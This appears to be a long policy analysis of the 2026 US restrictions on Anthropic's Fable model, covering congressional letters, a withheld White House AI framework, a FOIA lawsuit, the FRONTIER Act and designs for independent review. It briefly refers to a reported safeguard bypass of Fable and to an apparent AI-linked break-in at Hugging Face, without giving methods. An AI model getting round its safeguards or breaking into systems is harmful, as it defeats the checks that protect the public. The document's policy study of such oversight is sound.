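| 7. Did they first ask for a voluntary fix and share the facts? | They asked Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic says it got only "verbal evidence" | Both sides | Firm on the request, disputed on the rest |
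| 8 and 9. What were the criteria for lifting the order and restoring public access? | No criteria, only reasons given afterwards | Lutnick | Firm, but little use to other developers |
| 10. What were the criteria for granting a licence? | None | Nobody | Unanswered |
| 11. Who decides whether to restore access? | Lutnick signed the letters that restored it | Lutnick | Firm on who signed, unclear on who else had to agree |
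| 12. Will other developers get such letters, and will there be a public rule? | More rules are likely | Kessler | Vague |

The question about legal powers has the fullest answer. Mayer Brown found two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. The members had asked about both, along with a third provision that Mayer Brown does not list.

Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, testified that the order needed no interagency review, comparing it with a licence application. The members had asked about a different process, citing a part of the 2018 law that they read as requiring interagency work and public notice before the department identifies an emerging technology to control. Kessler's answers, as S&P Global (2026) reported them, don't explain why the department could skip those steps.

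The most serious gap is the lack of facts about foreign military use, the stated reason for the order. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account, says Lutnick gave no basis for considering the restrictions necessary. Duncan's *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (2026) offers one clue. It reports that officials had considered export controls some weeks earlier, after Anthropic gave a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos. Anthropic withdrew that access, and the administration held off.

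The Korean episode makes it more believable that officials were sincerely worried about who could get the models, but it doesn't show that a foreign military was about to get one. It also fits poorly with the later charge that Anthropic was reckless, since an objection without a formal order had apparently worked before.

The timing in June is better documented, though mostly through anonymous sources. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) describes several tense calls between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. It also cites a person familiar with Amazon's side, who said Amazon had raised its concerns in response to the administration's request for feedback. If so, officials were already asking other companies about Anthropic's model before Amazon reported the bypass, and they may have received other responses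 that nobody has published.

Lutnick's reasons for lifting the order, as reported, are too general for another developer to use because they don't set a level of risk that it would have to meet. In the 26 June letter, he cited "significant progress" and said the department had evaluated "diversion risks", the risk that the models would reach the wrong users, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later, he posted on X that the department had evaluated the risks "now presented" by both models, Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. The word "now" suggests that the risks had fallen. In a letter that Reuters saw, he tied the decision to promises from Anthropic, such as finding and addressing security risks, according to DW.

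### Why Lutnick could ignore the letter

Four members of Congress writing together have no legal power to make a department answer, but some of their colleagues do. Under the 2018 export-control law, the department must give certain information it has collected to a committee with jurisdiction if the committee's chair or senior minority member requests it. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, used a power of this kind in July to demand information about AI chip exports to China, according to the committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). Gregory Meeks, who complained at Kessler's hearing about policy made through private letters, is the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. He could make a similar demand about Fable, though the law may not cover the department's own analysis.

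On 3 August five Democratic senators sent another letter, this time to six senior officials. They asked for an unclassified response with a classified annex if necessary, which would keep one secret paragraph from holding up the whole answer. The letter, from the Office of Senator Gillibrand, included questions the House members had not asked, including whether outside experts could take part in the government's benchmarking, how a company could rebut a finding, and how officials keep records when they informally tell a developer to change a model. Those records matter because a change agreed over the phone might otherwise leave nothing for a court or a committee to review.

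The senators argued that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models. They noted that one blacklisted Chinese AI developer's share price had roughly doubled after the order against Anthropic. The order may have contributed to the rise, but there are many other possible reasons for it.

### A framework for companies' eyes only

By the time of the senators' letter, the administration had finished a document that might have answered several of these questions. Executive Order 14409 had directed officials to write a voluntary framework for developers who let the government examine their models before release. They met the 1 August deadline. Two days later, an unnamed White House official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but told Axios that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

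On 4 August the White House went over the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). The companies agreed to the arrangement. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only participating companies would get the details, and that the executive order doesn't require the White House to publish them.

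One leaked provision says that nothing in the framework restricts open models once their developers have released them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Otherwise the public knows little beyond what the executive order already says. The trusted partners, who get early access to the most capable models, are still unknown. In October it was unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Such a restriction could affect UK AISI, which often tests American models before release.

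In September, more than two dozen organisations signed a letter asking the White House to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the effort, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that usually opposes regulation, to the consumer advocates at Public Citizen. They also wanted officials to include Congress, and warned that secrecy could entrench the biggest developers. Those developers have already read the rules, so they can prepare for them before start-ups can.

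### Protect Democracy's requests and lawsuit

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records. Agencies can withhold material covered by one of nine exemptions, but they must release whatever they can reasonably separate from it. On 7 August the nonprofit Protect Democracy sent the same request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and Kessler's bureau.

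Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) seeks the complete text of the framework, records of the legal authority behind it, and records identifying the companies that officials included, invited or considered. It also seeks the terms of participation, the legal authority and the companies involved for GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse in which the government and AI companies coordinate repairs to software flaws.

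Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, after none of the agencies had agreed to expedite its requests. Its *Complaint* (2026) says the group is not seeking classified information, and it leaves out the benchmarks and the thresholds for covered models. The requests don't cover any model's test results or the evidence behind the order against Fable. If Protect Democracy won completely, the public would learn what rules the government now follows but might still not learn whether Fable was dangerous. The rules are probably easier to obtain than the evidence about Fable.

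When it sued, Protect Democracy asked the court to order the agencies to finish their search by 15 September and to produce the records, or justify withholding them, by 30 September. The two sides instead reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request, dropping the lists of participating companies and asking for the documents identifying the trusted partners.

On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records (60 pages) it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), which summarises the government's letter and its list of withheld records.

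| Withheld records | Pages | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, privileged government communications |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Privileged government communications |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, from 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

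The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the administration refused despite the September agreement. No court seems to have ruled on the refusal by early December.

The list of withheld records shows that officials were already clearing trusted partners on 25 June, five weeks before they finished the framework. When Protect Democracy asked for the legal authority behind both programmes, the government identified only one record, a draft executive order. The draft dates from nine days before President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 and seven weeks before the White House announced GOLD EAGLE. The agencies listed no fuller legal analysis, though lawyers may have written one that the search missed. They also listed no terms of participation for GOLD EAGLE.

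Some of the grounds for withholding the framework look weak. The national-security exemption applies only to properly classified information, and in August an official described the framework as unclassified. That official may have been wrong, or someone may have classified the document later, which the rules allow even after a request has arrived, provided a senior official supervises it. If only some passages are classified, the government should normally black those out and release the rest. The government said it could not separate anything, but this is hard to believe of the provision about open models, which seems harmless and which Axios has already described.

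The 2015 law also fits poorly, because it protects information about threats and defences that companies and the government share with each other, not procedures for reviewing products. The Supreme Court ruled in *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001) that the exemption for privileged communications did not cover documents an agency had exchanged with outsiders pursuing their own interests, which seems to describe AI companies discussing how the government will review their products. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) called the text that the companies reviewed a draft, so the government might argue that they saw a different document, though the withheld version dates from four days before the meeting.

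The government could still win. Judges rarely overrule officials who say that publication would harm national security, and the government does not automatically lose the exemption from disclosure by showing a document to a few companies.

### Should the framework stay private?

The administration has better arguments for withholding the framework than those its official gave in August. The framework probably describes how the government stores unreleased models and guards against insider threats, since the executive order calls for such protections. Publishing those details would help a hostile intelligence service trying to steal a model.

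Developers also join voluntarily, and they hand over products worth billions of dollars. The law firm Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* calls confidentiality protections critical for developers who want to keep their models from spreading further. A company that expects the press to report its dealings with the government may not take part, and officials would then learn about a dangerous new ability only on the day of release. Officials can also revise a private document within days when a new model shows that the old procedure doesn't work.

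Secrecy makes most sense for the list of trusted partners. Suppose 40 banks and hospitals get early access to a model that is very good at finding security flaws. A criminal gang with the list would know which networks to break into if it wanted to reach the model, and could guess that organizations not on the list still had flaws the model would have found.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and others have already read the framework. This mostly undercuts the worry about developers designing a model to slip past the review, because the developers most likely to build such a model are the ones the White House briefed. Protect Democracy also says the framework only refers to the classified thresholds, so the text may not reveal what they are.

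The risk of spying is a valid reason to withhold parts of the framework from the public. Governments often share sensitive documents with contractors under confidentiality agreements without being expected to publish them. But the risk is no reason to keep the framework from members of Congress, who regularly read far more sensitive material. It also doesn't apply to every part of the text, since a foreign spy would gain almost nothing from learning which agency reviews a model, how long the review takes, or whether and how a company can appeal.

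The need to protect companies' secrets justifies withholding what they submit, but not the framework, which officials wrote. The best course would probably be to publish most of the seven-page framework, black out the security arrangements, and release the number of trusted partners and the criteria for choosing them without the names. The government has not publicly explained why it couldn't do this.

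### What outsiders can test for themselves

Researchers can test a model that is already on sale without anyone's permission, although developers may close the accounts of people who try too many attacks. They can measure how well its safeguards resist attacks, as FAR.AI did in July. If the model is open-weight, they can also remove the safeguards and measure its full ability. These tests make outsiders quite good at answering the members' fifth question, which was whether attackers already have other tools that do the same job.

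Congress and the public can't test a model after the government has taken it off the market. For almost three weeks in June, no independent laboratory could try the Amazon technique on Fable. The model came back with a new classifier designed to block that technique, so a failed attempt today is weak evidence about the safeguards that worried officials on 12 June.

Outsiders also can't see intelligence about foreign hackers or a developer's records of who used the model and for what. They can't tell whether a model is over the government's threshold, because the threshold is secret. Protect Democracy's complaint raises a related problem. After OpenAI and METR published their accounts of the Hugging Face break-in, other researchers began working on ways to prevent another one. Those outside the briefings can't know whether the government's review already tests for such behaviour, so they may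 duplicate its work or leave a gap because they assume the review covers it.

Outside testing is also difficult because the public version of a closed model often refuses dangerous tasks. In a hypothetical example, a university gives Model G 50 tasks from a public hacking benchmark. The model refuses 30 of them and solves 15 of the other 20, for a score of 30%. A government laboratory runs the same tasks with the safeguards off, and the model solves 40, or 80%. Both scores are correct, but the university can't tell from its own result how dangerous the model would be to someone who got past the safeguards.

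Suppose the university also finds that a free model with its safeguards removed solves 38 of the 50 tasks. The university still needs the government's score of 40 to show that the two models are about equally dangerous on tasks like these.

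## Proposals for independent review of government judgements

The university in that example could get its answer from somebody who had seen the government's score and could be trusted to compare it with the free model's. A reviewer with that job would need five things:

1. Access to all the secret evidence, including failed runs and tests that officials decided not to use.
2. Independence from the agency that made the decision and from every developer, including the restricted company's rivals.
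3. Enough technical skill to notice a bad test.
4. Power to change the decision, or at least to delay it.
5. A duty to publish its conclusions.

A review can be useless if the reviewers lack any one of access, skill or power. The Energy Department's experts on Iraq's aluminium tubes had access and skill but no power. METR had the skill to investigate the attack on Hugging Face but at first lacked full access.

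### Four reviewers with a record

Britain has the closest precedent for publishing reviews of secret technical work. In 2010 the Chinese telecoms company Huawei opened a centre in Oxfordshire where security-cleared engineers took apart the equipment it sold to British phone networks. Huawei owned the centre and paid for it, so in 2014 the government set up an oversight board to check that the engineers could work independently. The board began publishing annual reports in 2015.

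In 2019 the board wrote that it could give "only limited assurance" that the long-term risks to national security were manageable, and it gave specific reasons. One product contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, and some were years out of date. The engineers also could not generally confirm that the code they inspected was the code running in British networks. These details showed readers that Huawei's engineering was poor without giving hackers a working attack.

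The board was weaker on independence and power. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre chaired it, and a Huawei executive was the deputy chair. It also had no say in what the government did with its findings. In July 2020, ministers banned new Huawei equipment from 5G networks, mainly because American sanctions had changed which chips Huawei could use. The board's job was to review Huawei's products, so it did not review that decision.

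Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation is an outside lawyer with a high security clearance who reports on how ministers, police and intelligence agencies use terrorism laws. The government must put the reviewer's annual reports before Parliament. In 2016 David Anderson, who then held the post, also reviewed whether the agencies needed their powers to collect data in bulk. He brought in a former technical director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and a barrister who had worked as a special advocate. They examined about 60 secret case studies and published their conclusions within months. They found a proven case for three of the four powers and a case that was "not yet proven" for the fourth, hacking equipment in bulk.

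Anderson's review shows that a small team can judge secret technical claims quickly and explain the result in public. But ministers appoint the reviewer and don't have to accept the recommendations.

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves intelligence surveillance, normally hears only from the government. Since 2015 it has had to keep a list of outside advisers, called amici curiae, and appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless the judge finds this inappropriate. In 2018 three advisers criticised the FBI's rules for searching intercepted messages, partly because the FBI did not properly record which searches were about Americans. The judge ruled against the FBI, a higher court upheld the ruling on record-keeping, and the FBI rewrote its rules. The government published redacted versions of the opinions in 2019.

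The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's outside advisers take part only when a judge invites them. None took part when the court approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors or omissions in those applications. The legal questions had seemed routine, and the mistakes were in the facts. Disputes about AI models are also likely to be about facts, so a reviewer who appears only for new legal questions would miss many of them.

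The fourth body, the US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, gained its legal powers because the Atomic Energy Commission had ignored its advice. In a June 1956 letter to the commission, the committee said it lacked the information to be sure that a planned reactor near Detroit could run without danger to the public. The commission approved construction in August anyway. It did not publish the letter at first, but members of Congress heard about it from one of the commissioners. In 1957 Congress required the committee to review every application to build or run a power reactor, and required its reports to be published except for classified parts.

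The committee has up to 15 members, mostly engineers and scientists. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which now licenses reactors, can reject the committee's advice. But the commission normally needs the committee's report before it can license a new reactor, so if it rejects the advice, it has to do so in public.

| | Sees the secret evidence? | Independent? | Technical skill | Power | Publishes? |
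|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei oversight board | Yes | Weakly, with a government chair and a Huawei deputy | High | None | Yes, yearly |
| Independent Reviewer | Yes | Mostly, though ministers appoint the reviewer | Borrowed when needed | None | Yes, through Parliament |
| Surveillance court advisers | What the judge considers relevant | Yes | Mainly legal | None, but the judge they advise has it | No, the government releases redacted opinions |
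| Reactor committee | Yes | Partly, since the regulator appoints its members | High | Can hold up a licence | Yes, except classified parts |

None of the four reviewers can cancel a decision. The surveillance court's advisers got the FBI's rules changed because the court could reject those rules, and the reactor committee gets attention because the regulator has to wait for it. The Huawei board and the Independent Reviewer rely on embarrassing the government, which is slow and doesn't always work.

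### Panels, inspectors general and courts

A reviewer for AI restrictions could follow several of these examples. A standing panel of cleared engineers, similar to the reactor committee, would have the technical skill and could start work within hours. But if the panel could only advise, the Commerce Secretary could keep a restriction even if the panel objected to it.

Inspectors general, who investigate federal departments from within, already have a legal right to most of their departments' records, and their reviews can be thorough. After the Page case, the Justice Department's inspector general examined 25 other surveillance applications and found apparent errors or poorly supported facts in all of them. But the Page investigation took more than 20 months, while the order against Fable lasted 18 days. An inspector general would therefore be better at finding a pattern across many restrictions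 than at correcting one while it is in force.

A specialist court has the power that the others lack. Federal judges serve for life, and the Chief Justice chooses which of them sit on the surveillance court, so the department that issued an order couldn't replace them. Most federal judges lack technical skill, a problem Britain addresses by pairing judges with experts. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a senior judge must approve the most intrusive surveillance warrants after a minister signs them, and a panel of technologists, which Anderson recommended, advises the judges' office.

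This combination looks like the best option for AI too. Engineers would answer the narrow questions, such as whether a bypass works, how often, what else it unlocks and whether a free model gives the same help. A judge would then decide whether the answers justify the restriction, and could end it if they don't.

### Rules that make a decision reviewable

Even a well-designed court would struggle to review a decision delivered by phone call. In August, De Mooy proposed standards for the review programme under Executive Order 14409 that would give a reviewer something definite to examine. Every review would end in one of five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length to gather more evidence, or restriction under a named legal power. Officials would have to give written reasons for each outcome, tied to published standards.

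The developer would receive an explanation of the evidence and reasoning, with only narrow redactions for national security. It would also have a way to get the restriction lifted and could appeal to another government authority. The government would announce restrictions promptly and publish each year how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. If the reviewing agency failed to report, it would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures would force Congress to decide whether the programme should continue.

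These rules would have mattered most for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI had no formal order to appeal. De Mooy's scheme would have required officials to record a limited deployment and explain it in writing.

The appeal is the weakest part of her proposal because she doesn't specify who would hear it. President Trump reportedly approved the June order himself, so an appeal from the Commerce Department to the White House would have been pointless.

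De Mooy also wants the model to go on sale if the review runs out of time, unless the government invokes a legal power and states its grounds. This would stop officials from restricting a model by doing nothing. But an administration that disliked the reviews could end them by not hiring enough evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raises this problem with OpenAI's proposed framework for federal regulation, which would also let developers release a model if the government's evaluator missed its deadline.

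### Most of the bills check developers

De Mooy's rules are aimed at the government, while most of the AI bills before Congress are aimed mainly at companies. A body that is good at finding problems at OpenAI may have no right to examine the Commerce Department's reasons for restricting the company.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the most detailed of the bills, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The details below come from the July text and may change, since Trahan has released a revised version.

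The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by a new under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department. At least every six months, the organisation would report on whether the developer's safety measures are adequate. It would send the report to the developer and the department at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a redacted copy. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

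Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far, partly because it leaves detailed technical standards out of the law and relies on verifiers instead. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in *What They're Saying* from Lori Trahan's office, sees outside evaluation as a way to build expertise beyond the executive branch. That expertise would also be useful for checking the government, but the bill gives verifiers no role in reviewing the Secretary's orders, and they depend on his department for their licences.

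Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The announcement from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promises required safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop dangerous models. Maloy described an outside check on the companies' work. Transformer reported in December that the draft would also put government evaluators inside AI companies. The announcement promises "due process", which matters most to a company that thinks the government has made a mistake, but doesn't explain what that would involve.

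The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before the release of an advanced model, according to Transformer. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026), Schiff also supported independent monitors inside AI companies. If a developer needs approval first, officials can keep a model off the market by not deciding, without issuing an order. The developer would then need a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal a refusal more than a review of emergency orders.

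Other proposals would also check developers. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want the Energy Department to run compulsory tests before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Massachusetts Senate has passed a provision that would require independent evaluators to test the most capable models. The state House version lacks it, and the two chambers have until 5 January 2027 to agree, according to Mendelsohn's *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026).

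Anthropic took a different approach in a draft bill that leaked in October. Neely (2026) reported in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* that the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to block a release, and that the test would be an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. A judge would thus check the government's judgement before a restriction began. The proposal would have helped Anthropic in June. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

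| Proposal | Whose judgement does it check? | Who does the checking? |
|---|---|---|
| De Mooy's standards | The government's | Another government authority |
| FRONTIER Act, verification | Developers' | Licensed private verifiers |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | The government's | The Commerce Secretary, then a court |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Mainly developers' | Outside checkers and the government |
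| MONITOR Act | Developers' | The government, before release |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Developers' | The Energy Department |
| Massachusetts provision | Developers' | Independent evaluators |
| Anthropic's draft | The government's | A judge, before the restriction |

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The July text would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The definition requires a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

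The procedure has two stages, starting with a provisional order that takes effect when the developer receives it and can last up to 45 days. Before issuing one, the Secretary must normally give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem, but can skip this step if the danger is too imminent. A final order can last up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it by making a new finding. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it. The House members asked for those conditions in the Fable case but never learned them in advance.

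The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has another 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must share "all information" behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. The clause has no exception for classified evidence and no procedure for showing it to a company whose staff lack clearances, so the rule might fail the first time it is applied.

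The bigger weakness is that the Secretary runs the hearing. The Secretary can appoint a hearing officer, but that officer doesn't have to come from outside the department. The Secretary must consult the under secretary but doesn't need that official's agreement. Courts could strike down a final order as arbitrary, which would be a big improvement on export-control law. They couldn't review a provisional order until a final one had replaced it, unless the developer challenged the law itself as unconstitutional.

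An order as short as the one against Fable would therefore probably end before a judge could examine the evidence. The public might not see the order, because the bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones. The Secretary would have to publish the written reasons for lifting a provisional order early, but the department could let one expire without publishing anything. Four congressional committees would get a copy of the order within three days, with any classified material in an annex.

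The bill is also unclear about comparison tests. It counts help with a weapon only if that help is "not publicly available", which should exclude anything a free model already provides. But a separate exception for public information applies only if the information is available from a source "other than a foundation model", the bill's term for a general-purpose AI model. Anthropic could cite the first clause and point to Kimi K2.7, and the government could cite the second in reply. Congress should resolve this ambiguity in the text, because it could decide a case like Fable's.

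Finally, the bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might avoid the rule by giving another reason. Lutnick's June letter, for example, was about foreign military-intelligence users, which he could argue is a different ground. The rule is also hard to apply to informal requests. The bill makes an improper restriction unenforceable, but a company that has agreed to a request, as OpenAI did, has no order to resist and may not want to sue.

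### An urgent order that lapses without confirmation

Governments already let officials begin urgent surveillance first and require approval soon afterwards. In Britain, an urgent warrant under the 2016 Act can take effect without a judge's approval, but a judge must approve it by the end of the third working day. In the United States, the attorney general can authorise emergency surveillance for intelligence purposes but must apply to the surveillance court within seven days.

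Reviewing an AI restriction would take longer because it requires testing. UK AISI's standard round of testing takes one to two weeks, so 14 days is a reasonable limit. The table shows how a 14-day review by a judge and a team of cleared engineers could have worked for the order of 12 June.

| Day | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 June | The order takes effect. The Commerce Department sends the reviewer all its evidence, and sends Anthropic the reasons and the unclassified evidence. |
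| 3 | 15 June | The engineers finish rerunning the prompts in the Amazon report. If the bypass doesn't work and there is no other evidence, the judge can end the order. |
| 5 | 17 June | Anthropic submits its reply, including any comparison tests. |
| 12 | 24 June | The engineers finish trying the bypass on harder tasks and running the same tasks on other models. |
| 14 | 26 June | The judge confirms, narrows or ends the order. Without a decision, it lapses. |
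| 21 | 3 July | The reviewer publishes an unclassified summary. |
| 44 | 26 July | A confirmed order lapses unless the judge confirms it again on up-to-date evidence. |

On day 14 the judge would need to find reasonable grounds to think that the model is dangerous, that attackers couldn't get the same help elsewhere, and that a milder measure wouldn't be enough. By day 44 the government should have to show that each of these is more likely than not. It would have had six weeks to run the tests, so uncertainty would no longer be a good excuse.

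The timetable would not have shortened Fable's absence much, because Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, four days after the order would have lapsed. The main benefit would have been a tested answer on how much else the bypass unlocked, with a public summary. The difference would be much larger for an order the government wanted to keep. Under the July FRONTIER text, the Secretary's findings alone could have kept a provisional order issued on 12 June in force until 27 July, and a final order until 25 October, unless a court intervened.

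A developer could try to exploit the deadline by refusing to hand over the model or its records, so the deadline should be paused while the reviewer waits for something the developer controls, but not for delays by the government. If the tests need more time, the judge could allow one seven-day extension and would have to tell Congress why.

Open-weight models also need a different default. If an order against Fable lapses by mistake, the government can issue another and Anthropic can switch the model off again. But if an order delaying the release of an open-weight model lapses, thousands of people may download the model that evening, and no later order can recall those copies. For these models, it would be safer to keep the order in force until the judge decides, and to make the judge explain any delay past day 14.

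### Objections to outside review

Under this timetable the restriction starts immediately, so a reviewer could constrain officials in an emergency only after the restriction has begun. Officials who worry about such constraints would have a much stronger objection to Anthropic's leaked draft, because asking a judge first takes time even if the court is quick. A reviewer could still end a justified order by mistake, and one such mistake could do great harm. But officials who keep a bad order in place also do harm. Nobody has good enough data to say which mistake would be more common.

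The shortage of experts is a harder problem. The reviewer needs people who understand frontier models, hold security clearances and don't work for a developer or the agency that made the decision. Few people meet all these conditions, and several cases may arrive at once. If the government issued three urgent orders a year at random times, and each review took two weeks, at least two reviews would have about a 21% chance of overlapping. With eight orders a year, the chance would be about 92%. The restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 overlapped, so one team might have had two cases within its first month.

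Clearing reviewers in advance would help, since a security clearance can take months. Some reviewers could be retired officials or come from the national laboratories and universities, and Britain might lend others. If a country can't find ten qualified reviewers, it should probably also question whether the original assessment had enough qualified staff.

Reviewers could also become too friendly with the companies. Many of the people who best understand these models have worked at one of the big developers, hold its shares or hope to work there. The FRONTIER Act bars verifiers with conflicts of interest and asks the Government Accountability Office to report each year on whether they are independent of the industry. But each developer would choose its own verifier, and a verifier known for critical reports might get fewer clients. The Huawei centre is somewhat reassuring because its engineers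 were very critical of the company that paid them. They also had the backing of a government-led board and an annual outside audit of their independence. For reviews of restrictions, the court should pick and pay the engineers, and it should exclude anyone with a stake in a rival, since rivals gain when a model is withdrawn.

Each additional reader of a secret file slightly increases the risk of a leak. Reviewers could limit that risk by reading the most sensitive material only on government premises, as members of Congress and special advocates often do. A team of about ten would also be small compared with the number of officials who already have access. Information about Fable leaked even without independent review, and a reviewer's summary would have given the public a more careful account than anonymous officials did.

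The hardest problem is political control of appointments. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the under secretary who runs its system, without the Senate confirmation that the department's other under secretaries need. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that this was probably a drafting accident, because an earlier draft gave the same duties to the director of CAISI. Even if it was an accident, an official whom the Secretary can replace would find it hard to tell him that his order was a mistake.

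Recent experience with American oversight bodies is discouraging. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice required by law. The same month, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone networks. The reactor committee had better protection because Congress had written its duties into law. In May 2025 Trump ordered cuts to its staff and functions, but only to the minimum its legal duties require.

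A new reviewer would therefore be safest if Congress created it, guaranteed its funding, and gave the final decision to judges whom the president can't dismiss. It still wouldn't be immune to political pressure, because presidents choose judges and Congress can cut budgets. But a president who wanted a different answer about one model would have to wait years for new judges, and an urgent order would lapse in 14 days.
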